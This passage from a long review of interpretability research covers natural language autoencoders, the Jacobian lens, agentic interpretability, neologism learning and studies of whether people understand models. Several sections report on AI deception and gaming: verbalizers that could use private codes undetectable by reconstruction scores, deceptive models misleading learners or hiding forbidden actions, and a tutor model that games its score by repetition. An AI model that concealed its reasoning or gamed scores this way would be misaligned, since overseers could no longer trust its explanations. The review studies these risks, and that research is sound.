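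Denamganaï proves a more general point. Suppose a verbalizer swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" whenever it writes either, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts. If $\pi$ is any reversible change of wording, the new pair is

$$V'(h)=\pi(V(h)),\qquad R'(z)=R(\pi^{-1}(z))$$

so $R'(V'(h))=R(V(h))$. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a human reader now learns that the model plans to rhyme with "mouse". Starting from normal English and penalising departures from it makes such a code less likely, but the score itself can't rule one out. Denamganaï also cites a study that started an autoencoder on implausible claims. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one, although judges considered about ten times fewer of its claims plausible.

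Denamganaï then tested the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and false ones that changed one or two details, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model had to pick the true account. Its results were scaled so that 0 was its result with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100 was perfect. It scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma when it read the autoencoders' descriptions, and 92 to 100 when it read the conversation itself. In other tests, the descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from, which fits the advice to trust themes over details. Private codes did not explain the low scores, and an activation oracle scored only 19.

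Anyone could look up these facts in the conversation. The more important test concerned a fact about the model itself, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing had similar trouble with hints and suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's classifier suggests instead that, at least in these two models, the activations contained the information but the verbalizer omitted it.

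### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens avoids some of these problems because no language model writes the readout. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its table of average derivatives for layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$, covers effects on the final activations at the same token $t$ and all later tokens $t'$, across 1,000 texts:

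$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad p_\ell=\text{softmax}(\text{LN}(h_\ell J_\ell^{\top})\,W_U)$$

If $J_\ell$ left the activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Averaging makes the readout a list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. For example, the researchers asked Claude to work out $3^2-2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence. In the later layers, the readout contained "nine" and then "seven", though Claude wrote neither word.

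Each word in the readout has its own direction, so researchers can test the readout by swapping directions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer. When researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the activation pattern for each concept into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

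The lens therefore captures the part of an activation that matters for what the model can report, and misses most of the rest. It also identifies only concepts that fit in a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) has the model generate longer phrases from the lens's words, such as "black hole" from "black". A separate calculation then scores each phrase against the activation. Averaged over five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6 per cent of 2,400 test sentences with the original lens and 54.5 per cent with an improved one.

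| Method | What it learns from | What it returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers | An answer to a question | It can guess from the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Summaries, then the reconstruction error | Several short passages | False details may cost it little |
| Jacobian lens | Average effects on later activations | A ranked list of words | It misses what has no one-token name |

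*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, but adds that the lens finds the variables in a computation and reveals little about how the model computes them. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, the lens identifies entities but few activities.

### Beliefs, desires and other attitudes

A list of words also doesn't show what the model does with them. If "Russian" appears in a readout, the model may have concluded that the user is Russian, may be considering the possibility, or may be about to write in Russian. People distinguish these cases with propositional attitudes, such as believing, doubting and hoping. These are attitudes towards a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as that the user is Russian.

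The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that explanations of AI should take this form. He challenges researchers to build a thought logger, a system that would use the facts about an AI system's computation to list its attitudes over time. Ideally, it would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it. For the hospital's model, an entry that directly answers the radiologist's question might read: "believes that the heart is enlarged, because the note mentions an earlier scan". Chalmers is open to including states other than ordinary human attitudes, so the proposal needn't assume that models have beliefs in the full human sense.

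Natural language autoencoders come closer to this than a list of words does, because they write sentences. The description of the blackmail test has the right form, since it expresses a suspicion that someone constructed the scenario. But a thought logger has to get the proposition right, and Denamganaï's results suggest that the descriptions often can't distinguish a true proposition from a similar false one. For example, "the user asks about trademarks" and "the user asks about copyright" share a theme but are different propositions.

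The attitude is even harder to establish. A belief affects many kinds of behaviour. If a model believed that a user was Russian, this should affect the language of its reply and also, for instance, which currency or public holidays it assumed. Researchers could edit "Russian" in the description to "Spanish", steer the model with the difference and see whether all of these changed together. The experiment with rewarded and penalised numbers is a first step, but it covered only one kind of choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against judging the strength of a belief by how often the descriptions mention it.

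Practical obstacles also prevent a complete log. Each description takes about 500 tokens, covers one layer at one position, and doesn't show which part of the activation led to which sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations to save work. Averaging made it easier to notice that a model had invented a result over a long passage, but harder to find a Taboo word, which appeared mainly at one position.

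### When the state is visual

Nobody seems to have published a natural language autoencoder trained on visual tokens. Among the nearest methods, LatentLens returns words or stored phrases. Feucht and colleagues instead used attention heads that read printed text. The Jacobian lens has been applied to a picture in at least one published example, where its readout showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a face.

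The method would in principle transfer to visual tokens, because the loss treats an activation as a list of numbers wherever it comes from. The amount of text required would be an obstacle, since describing all 256 visual tokens of one photograph in Gemma 3 would take about 128,000 tokens of prose. The first stage of training would also need a substitute for Claude's summaries of the preceding text. Captions would be the natural choice, but they mostly name objects, so the verbalizer might start with the same bias towards nouns that affects LatentLens.

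The greater problem is information that has no words. Suppose two squiggles have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the verbalizer describes both as "a curved black line". The reconstructor then has to return the same estimate for both. The best it can do is the midpoint, which gives each a squared error of

$$\frac{\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert^2}{4}$$

If the two activations are close together, this error is tiny, and training does little to make the descriptions more specific. But the models that Shahgir and colleagues trained to match squiggles depended on such small differences. Descriptions could explain a high fraction of the variance and still miss these differences, just as near-perfect reconstructions did not keep OpenVLA's robot arm working.

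## How could a language model teach people about itself?

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should explain themselves as a good teacher would, by first finding out what each person already believes. A description of an activation is the same for every reader, so a radiologist deciding whether to trust a diagnosis and an engineer looking for a fault would each have to search it for what they needed.

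### Agentic interpretability

The proposal, from Google DeepMind, has three parts. The language model takes the initiative, for example by clarifying something before the user asks. It explains over many turns of conversation. It also keeps a mental model of the user, a working picture of what she knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help her build a mental model of the language model. This picture can be implicit, as when the language model remembers that she has never heard of gravitational waves, or explicit, as in a written map of what she has and hasn't understood.

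To teach well, an AI tutor needs a mental model of the student as well as the ability to hold a conversation. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine a student who gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation of the arithmetic, but her mistake is about which term to isolate first. A tutor with a mental model of her would notice the pattern and try something else.

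Kim and colleagues call the usual methods "inspective" because researchers open up the model and examine it. A circuit or a heatmap is the same for every viewer, but in agentic interpretability the user is part of the method because their replies determine what comes next. Inspective explanations usually serve another goal, such as debugging. Kim and colleagues also value people's understanding for its own sake, because they fear that people will otherwise fall behind increasingly capable models.

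This makes the proposal a form of pedagogical explanation, which is tailored to a particular learner and judged by what the learner then understands. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same standard to AI systems that make scientific discoveries. The strongest test, according to the paper, would be whether scientists taught by such a system can solve problems they could not before.

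### An invented conversation

Suppose again that the hospital's model based its diagnosis only on a sentence in the note about an earlier scan. If the radiologist asks once why it diagnosed an enlarged heart, it might reply that the heart looks wide on the X-ray. The following invented conversation shows how a teaching model could do better, assuming it can use a program to repeat the diagnosis with different inputs.

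> "Which do you think mattered more, the X-ray or the note?" the model wrote. The radiologist chose the X-ray because the heart was visibly wide. "I'll test that by keeping the note and swapping in a healthy patient's X-ray," the model wrote. "What should happen?" She expected the diagnosis to change to normal. "It stayed the same," the model wrote. "Now I'll put your X-ray back and delete the sentence about the earlier scan." She guessed that the diagnosis would stay the same again, since the heart was still wide. "It changed to normal," the model wrote. "So what would you expect if a note were out of date?" She said, "You'd repeat the old finding whatever the X-ray showed."

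The single reply would have strengthened her false belief. In the conversation, the model revealed that belief by asking for a prediction, then chose a test that contradicted it. She now has a rule she can apply to other patients, though two tests on one case are weak evidence for it.

The evidence came from the repeated diagnoses, not from the model's description of itself. If the model had only described what would happen, she would have had little reason to believe it, because the untrained model that Li and colleagues studied was usually wrong about such changes. Kim and colleagues allow inspective methods in the conversation but don't require them.

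### Choosing what to teach next

Kim and colleagues suggest that a model should look for the learner's zone of proximal development, an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. His *Mind in Society* (1978), quoted in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, defines the zone as the distance between what learners can do independently and what they can do with guidance from an adult or more capable peers. The radiologist needs no help to read an X-ray, and an attribution graph would probably be beyond her. She hadn't thought of swapping the X-ray, but she understood the result once the model suggested the swap, so that lesson fell within her zone.

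This idea involves more than choosing the right difficulty, because Vygotsky was interested in abilities that were still maturing. *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* argues that many accounts of "scaffolding", the support a teacher gives a learner, leave out what the support is supposed to build. By Vygotsky's standard, the conversation succeeded if the radiologist later thinks of such a test without help.

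There is some evidence on whether language models find the right level. Duan, Woodhead and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues*, studied online mathematics lessons. They placed a student's ability $a$ and a question's difficulty $b$ on one scale, so that the probability of a right answer is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

A student has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly when their ability $a$ equals the question's difficulty $b$, and a 73 per cent chance when $a$ is higher by 1. In 553 conversations with human tutors, students were more likely to answer the next related question correctly when the average gap $a-b$ was larger. Duan and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the same conversations and had it write the next question. On average, its questions were harder than those of 20 of 21 human tutors.

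GPT-5.4 may therefore aim too high, but the evidence is weak. The gap $a-b$ is also larger for more able students, who would do better on the next question anyway. The analysis fitted a straight line, which implies that the easiest question is always the best. This conflicts with Vygotsky's view that teaching should aim just beyond what students can do alone. GPT-5.4 also did not teach any of the students in the data.

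Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, tested whether models reason about what a learner knows. In their puzzle, a learner collects points by moving through a network but knows only some of its links. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path $\zeta$, and can reveal one link. An ideal teacher chooses the link $x$ with the highest expected benefit:

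$$U(x)=\sum_K P(K\mid\zeta)\,\big[V(K\cup\{x\})-V(K)\big]$$

Here $K$ is a set of links that the learner might know, and $V(K)$ is the most points she can collect with them. Suppose one link has an 80 per cent chance of being new to her and would gain her 5 points if it is new, while another has a 20 per cent chance and would gain her 10. The first is worth 4 points on average and the second 2, but a teacher who looked only at the rewards would choose the second.

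The ideal teacher best described most models' choices. When asked to list links the learner probably didn't know, the models wrote sensible lists, but the exercise did not reliably improve their later teaching. The same exercise had helped human teachers.

The puzzle also gave the teacher a complete map of what there was to learn. A model has no such map of itself, and Kim and colleagues accept that models have little understanding of why they perform well or badly. They compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to state the rules of their grammar. To address this, they propose "co-discovery", in which a person poses hypothetical cases, the model responds, and both work out the pattern.

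### Three hypothetical teachers

Kim and colleagues illustrate the proposal with three imaginary systems. The first is a model trained on a project's whole history, including experiments, code changes and discussions. It would work out what a developer doesn't know and suggest overlooked patterns or ways to find a fault. For example, a new engineer at OpenAI might have learned from such a model that the reward for a "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors with goblins. This system is the most practical of the three because the developer can check its suggestions against the project's records. But it would teach her mainly about how people built a model, and less about what happens inside it.

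The second is an imagined chess program that can talk. In an earlier study, researchers taught four leading grandmasters chess concepts from the program AlphaZero. The talking program would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then use a made-up name, "super_chess_37", to introduce a concept that people lack. It would set puzzles to suit the player, who could ask questions along the way.

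In the third, "open-model surgery", researchers would disable connections or amplify activations in a model while it explained how its behaviour was changing, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. Kim and colleagues think this could even help with a deceptive model, because its account would have to remain consistent with what the researchers could see inside it.

Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts are a small step in this direction. But after Lindsey injected the concept "bread", the model claimed to have intended a word that Lindsey had written into its response, so an intervention can make a model's account false without any intent to deceive. Disabling part of a model might also damage its ability to describe the effect. Researchers would therefore need to compare the model's explanations with separate measurements.

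### New words for a model's concepts

The name "super_chess_37" comes from an idea that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed a few months earlier in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that models have concepts that people have no words for. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, perhaps because it had found a pattern people had never noticed.

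Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words because long descriptions in existing words, though they can express almost anything, are hard to reuse and combine. People who had to define a house every time they mentioned one would have trouble talking about houseboats. A new word also helps researchers remember that a model's concept may differ from the nearest human one. If they label a neuron "sentiment", they may stop looking for the differences.

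In neologism learning, researchers add a new word $w$ to the vocabulary and train only its embedding $E_w$. Each training example has a request $x$ that contains the word, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a $w$ answer." It also has a preferred answer $y_c$, which shows the concept, and a rejected answer $y_r$, which doesn't. The training solves

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

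where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable, both in itself and compared with the rejected one. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Hewitt and colleagues tried to capture one of the model's own concepts by having a Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, so $w$ came to stand for what Gemma rates as good. Gemma gave its answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for an "extremely $w$" response and 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not $w$" one. When the request was for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma answered the first wording with effusive language and refused the second. A person could learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly. However, the scores are close,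 and refusals may account for much of the difference.

### Asking the model what a word means

In a later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 4B seven new words, using 2,100 training examples for each, and asked it to define them. One word stood for wrong answers. Although the training never described this concept, Gemma wrote that such answers were like "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

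To check a definition, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and saw whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation. If $m$ is a measurement such as the average number of sentences, the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{m-m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{training}}-m_{\text{base}}}$$

where $m_{\text{base}}$ is the value for the model's ordinary answers and $m_{\text{training}}$ the value for the preferred answers in the training data. A score of 100 per cent means that the model's answers showed the concept as strongly as the training data. The table gives the scores on 100 new questions for the word itself, for a longer description and for the best single synonym that Gemma offered.

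| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions did almost as well as the words, but Gemma didn't produce them alone. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into an instruction. Gemini may sometimes have copied Gemma's style instead of its definition, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect for the word "like". The instruction for wrong answers recommended random strings of characters. These would be wrong answers, which may be why the instruction scored above 100 per cent, but it describes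 the concept poorly.

A definition can also pass the test without teaching a person anything. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65 per cent of the gap. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms. Plug-in evaluation tests only whether a definition affects a model, so someone still has to test whether it helps a person. Denamganaï's argument about reversible changes of wording suggests that the scores of natural language autoencoders have the same limitation.

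People supplied these seven concepts and already knew the right definitions. A harder test used a property that has no obvious description, which was that Gemini assigned an answer a higher probability than a reference answer. With a new word for this property, Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word gave the researchers control over the concept, but to learn the concept themselves, they would still need a description they could understand and apply.

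Gemma could process its new words but not produce them, which is a drawback in a teacher. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the word's row in the output matrix, and uses several forms of question to enrich the word's meaning. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a word on written definitions of a concept instead of sample answers. This suits concepts that people can already define, so it is more useful for controlling a model than for learning from one.

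### Conversations with charts and pictures

The working systems closest to the proposal use a language model to explain something other than itself. In *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025), a user uploads a language model and types a question about it. Another language model rewrites the question, a routing program sends it to a suitable interpretability tool, and the user receives an interactive visualisation with an explanation in words. The results come from tools that examine the uploaded model, so they don't depend on that model's description of itself. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system that explains conflicts between a plan's goals.

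Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, added a simple check on what the user has misunderstood. Their system explains a small neural network that scores applications for a higher credit limit. Suppose a user is looking at a curve that shows how an applicant's score would change with the number of loans, and asks which factor mattered most. The curve can't answer that, because it covers only one factor. The system works in four steps:

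1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the chart on the screen can provide this.
3. If not, it explains why the chart can't support that conclusion.
4. It adds a chart that can, and keeps the first one visible for comparison.

Ordinary programs compute the charts, and the language model only chooses and describes them. The third step matters because people the researchers interviewed often kept their mistaken reading of the first chart even after seeing the right one. In a study with 316 participants, the full system made people better at recognising conclusions that a chart couldn't support.

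This is still some way from agentic interpretability. The system waits for a question and relies on the researchers' notes about what each kind of chart can and can't show. A model teaching people about itself would need similar notes about its own behaviour, and nobody has a complete set.

Pictures could also help teach concepts that have no name. Kim and colleagues' definition of a concept covers multimodal inputs and outputs as well as text. If a vision-language model distinguished two kinds of squiggle, it could show a learner examples of each and give her new ones to sort. It could then use her mistakes to choose the next examples, without either of them having to describe the shapes.

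### Objections and replies

One objection that Kim and colleagues discuss is that a model may mislead the learner. They accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model, and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as looking for hidden goals. They also argue that a long conversation gives a deceptive model many chances to contradict itself, especially during open-model surgery. In 2025, they thought it was a good time to develop the approach because the most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception. That is less reassuring now that AI systems have tried to hide forbidden actions, as Lindsey notes. A mental model of the learner could also help a deceptive system. It could use the radiologist's trust in X-rays, for example, to choose a false explanation she was likely to accept.

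A cooperative model can also mislead people. Mathur and Desai describe a travel assistant that recommends family-friendly parks and explains that the user had mentioned his child. He can't tell whether that remark influenced the recommendation or the assistant only used it to justify the recommendation afterwards. Personal details make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, so co-discovery addresses this problem only if the person and the model run real tests.

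Another objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine, whereas researchers can criticise a heatmap or circuit together and reach agreement. Kim and colleagues reply that the model could write a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which people could help correct. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that the explanation depends on the path the conversation took, which makes it hard to reproduce or to work out what caused what. A report doesn't solve this problem, but it would be more useful if it listed every test with its inputs and results. Other researchers could then repeat the tests, even if they could never repeat the conversation.

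Kim and colleagues largely concede that the approach sacrifices completeness. Conversation is an inefficient way to find every mechanism behind a behaviour. The radiologist learned that the model relied on the note, but the model may have other, untested faults, and it can point out only those it can recognise. Ruling out a dangerous behaviour therefore requires other methods, but a partial account may still help someone a lot in deciding how far to trust a diagnosis.

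The approach is also hard to improve automatically, because each trial needs a person. For people who want to change the model, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether it behaves more as those people intended. For people who want to learn one of its concepts, they suggest testing whether the learners can apply it correctly to new cases, such as chess positions that do or don't show "super_chess_37". Researchers could save time by using other language models as the learners during development and real people for the final test.

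*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) shows how such a substitute can go wrong. The researchers had an AI tutor plan five activities for each of 2,000 imaginary learners, and scored every teaching choice from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the learner's knowledge, goal and circumstances. They then trained an open model to correct the lowest-scoring cases. The average score for these cases rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans were which, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

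The score itself caused the problem. If $d_t$ is the choice in activity $t$ and $s(d_t)$ is how well it suits the learner, the plan's score for that kind of choice is

$$S=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}s(d_t)$$

The function $s$ stays the same throughout, as if the learner never learned anything. The highest score therefore comes from repeating the best first choice five times, and the trained model did this in every case. The educators noticed the repetition, but the score could not reflect it. Changing the score to account for the learner's progress reduced the apparent improvement but did not reverse it.

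That tutor taught ordinary subjects, but a model trained to explain itself to simulated learners could fail in the same way. Scoring it by how well a learner predicts its behaviour after each lesson would discourage repetition, because a repeated lesson soon stops improving the predictions. But the simulated learner would have to misunderstand things the way people do. A language model playing a radiologist might never make her mistake about the X-ray, in which case the teacher would get no practice correcting it.

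## Do people understand more after such explanations?

In the invented conversation, the radiologist learned that the hospital's model would repeat an outdated note whatever the X-ray showed. To test whether an explanation has taught people as much, researchers can ask them to predict the model's answer in a new case, count how many of its errors they catch, or record how well they do their own work with its help. The easiest method is to ask people how well they feel they understand the model, but their answers can be misleading.

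### Feeling and predicting

Suppose the radiologist predicts the model's answers in 20 new cases. The X-ray and the note agree in 10 cases and point to opposite diagnoses in the other 10. The model's answers always follow the note, but she thinks they depend on the X-ray, so she predicts only the first 10 correctly and scores 50 per cent. The model then writes her a fluent paragraph about the width of the heart shadow, and her rating of her own understanding rises from 3 to 6 out of 7. Her belief about the model hasn't changed, so she would still score 50 per cent. If she had seen that swapping the X-ray doesn't change the model's answer, she could have scored 100 per cent.

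The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of measure. With only the 10 cases in which the inputs agree, she would have scored 100 per cent before any explanation, leaving no room for improvement. The same problem arises whenever a model is usually right, because an expert can predict most of its answers by giving the correct ones. Cases are most informative when a right and a wrong idea of the model lead to different predictions. Chance also limits how high a score can be. If a model answers "normal" in 70 of 100 runs on the same case, nobody can expect to predict its individual answers more than 70 per cent of the time.

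Kim and colleagues describe prediction in general terms. Let $c=f(x,y)$ be some property of an input $x$ and an output $y$, such as whether the model would rate the output as good. The learner sees new examples and makes a guess $\hat c$ for each. Her score is the share of correct guesses:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat c_i=c_i]$$

This requires someone to look up the true value of $c$. Where nobody can, one suggestion is to measure a later result, such as a chess player's rating. Each measure can rise for reasons other than understanding.

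| Measure | What else can raise the score |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model's answer | Knowing the subject, if the model is usually right |
| Catching its errors | Distrusting everything it writes |
| Finishing a task | Accepting every answer from an accurate model |
| Feeling that one understands | A fluent explanation |

### Confidence and reliance

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

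The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was in each answer. This brought people's confidence closer to the model's and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. These are separate improvements. Someone who gives every answer a 60 per cent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated if 60 per cent of the answers are right, but she can't tell which ones to reject. A reader can learn from wording that signals doubt when to be careful, but she learns little about how the model works, so she might still be unable to predict its answer to the next question.

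*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined people working with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

The results for *Explanation Navigator* are more encouraging, since its users got better at recognising mistaken conclusions. But its charts described a small network, and people might learn less from a large model's explanation of itself.

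### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested chess experts on concepts taken from AlphaZero. This Google DeepMind model learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and represented each one as a direction in the model's activations.

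Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Let $z_t^+$ be its activation at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same step of a worse line. The researchers looked for a direction that was more strongly present throughout the preferred line:

$$v\cdot z_t^+\geq v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for all } t\leq T$$

Among the directions that met this condition, they favoured sparse ones, with few non-zero entries. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They took their positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

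Most of the resulting directions were useless for teaching. To filter them, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked the concept as a student. They counted a version as lacking a concept if it chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating it. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned more from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

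Requiring a student without the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A novelty test then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better copy. Passing this test is reasonable evidence that people seldom play such ideas, though a player could know an idea without having used it in a recorded game.

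Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
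|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson (25 per cent) and 24 of 51 afterwards (47 per cent). In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pushed pawn left Black's king weak enough for White to give up a queen, usually counted as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

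The statistics are weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each gain is a whole number, that pattern and average require a standard error of at least about 0.32. At 0.32 the average gain would still be statistically significant by the usual test, but with a slightly larger standard error it would not.

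The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, although the researchers had made that comparison for the AI student. It therefore can't rule out that the players simply learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely in players who already look for unusual ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept. It supports the claim that some of the world's best players can learn something from AlphaZero's solutions, but not that they learned the particular concepts.

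The lesson involved no conversation or written explanation, and the players never saw a name for any concept. The researchers used examples partly to avoid the ways generated explanations can fail. Even the researchers found it hard to say what the positions for one concept had in common, so a player could have learned to use an idea that nobody can state. A talking chess program of the kind Kim and colleagues imagine would justify its conversation only if it taught players better than this wordless lesson did.

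### Learning from an AI proof

When a grandmaster finds AlphaZero's move in a new position, he has predicted the model and probably found a better move than he would have before. In most other subjects, learning from a model and learning about it are easier to tell apart. During 2026, for example, mathematicians had to learn mathematics from a large number of AI proofs.

One of these proofs settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster a quantum computer can be on random inputs. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after reading its input $T$ times. Its probability of answering yes is then a polynomial in the input's bits, of degree at most $2T$. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup whose system found the proof, gives a small polynomial as an example:

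$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_4+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3$$

The influence of a bit is the change in $f$ when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. It is 0.25 for $x_4$, 0.02 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0.01 for $x_3$. According to the conjecture, such a polynomial always has a fairly influential bit, however many bits there are, unless its value hardly varies. If this is true, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then the next, and soon estimate the quantum computer's answer.

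The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had worked out this consequence with Andris Ambainis years before anyone proved the conjecture. Two days after the announcement, he wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because the proof checker Lean had accepted it and other experts had read and understood it. So he knew that the conjecture was true and what followed from it, but not why it was true.

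The experts were Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August. They read the AI's proof, sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter exposition, which Aaronson recommends reading first. Writing a new explanation of a proof for other people is much better evidence of understanding than feeling that one has followed it. But these four were unusually well prepared, so their success is little evidence of how fast other mathematicians could learn the proof. They also learned about polynomials rather than about the system that found the proof. Aaronson did not know how much Anthropic's model contributed to the result and how much the startup's own software did.

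Other proofs have been harder to learn from. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. He quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards this conjecture for many years and found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled the answer from statements scattered through the paper.

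Here an expert did learn through conversation with a model, but the case covers a single evening, and she did not report having understood the whole proof. Another model, Claude, may also have produced a more readable version. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a commentator who wrote that someone had asked Claude for one and received it. This evidence is second-hand and does not show whether anyone learned more from the new version.

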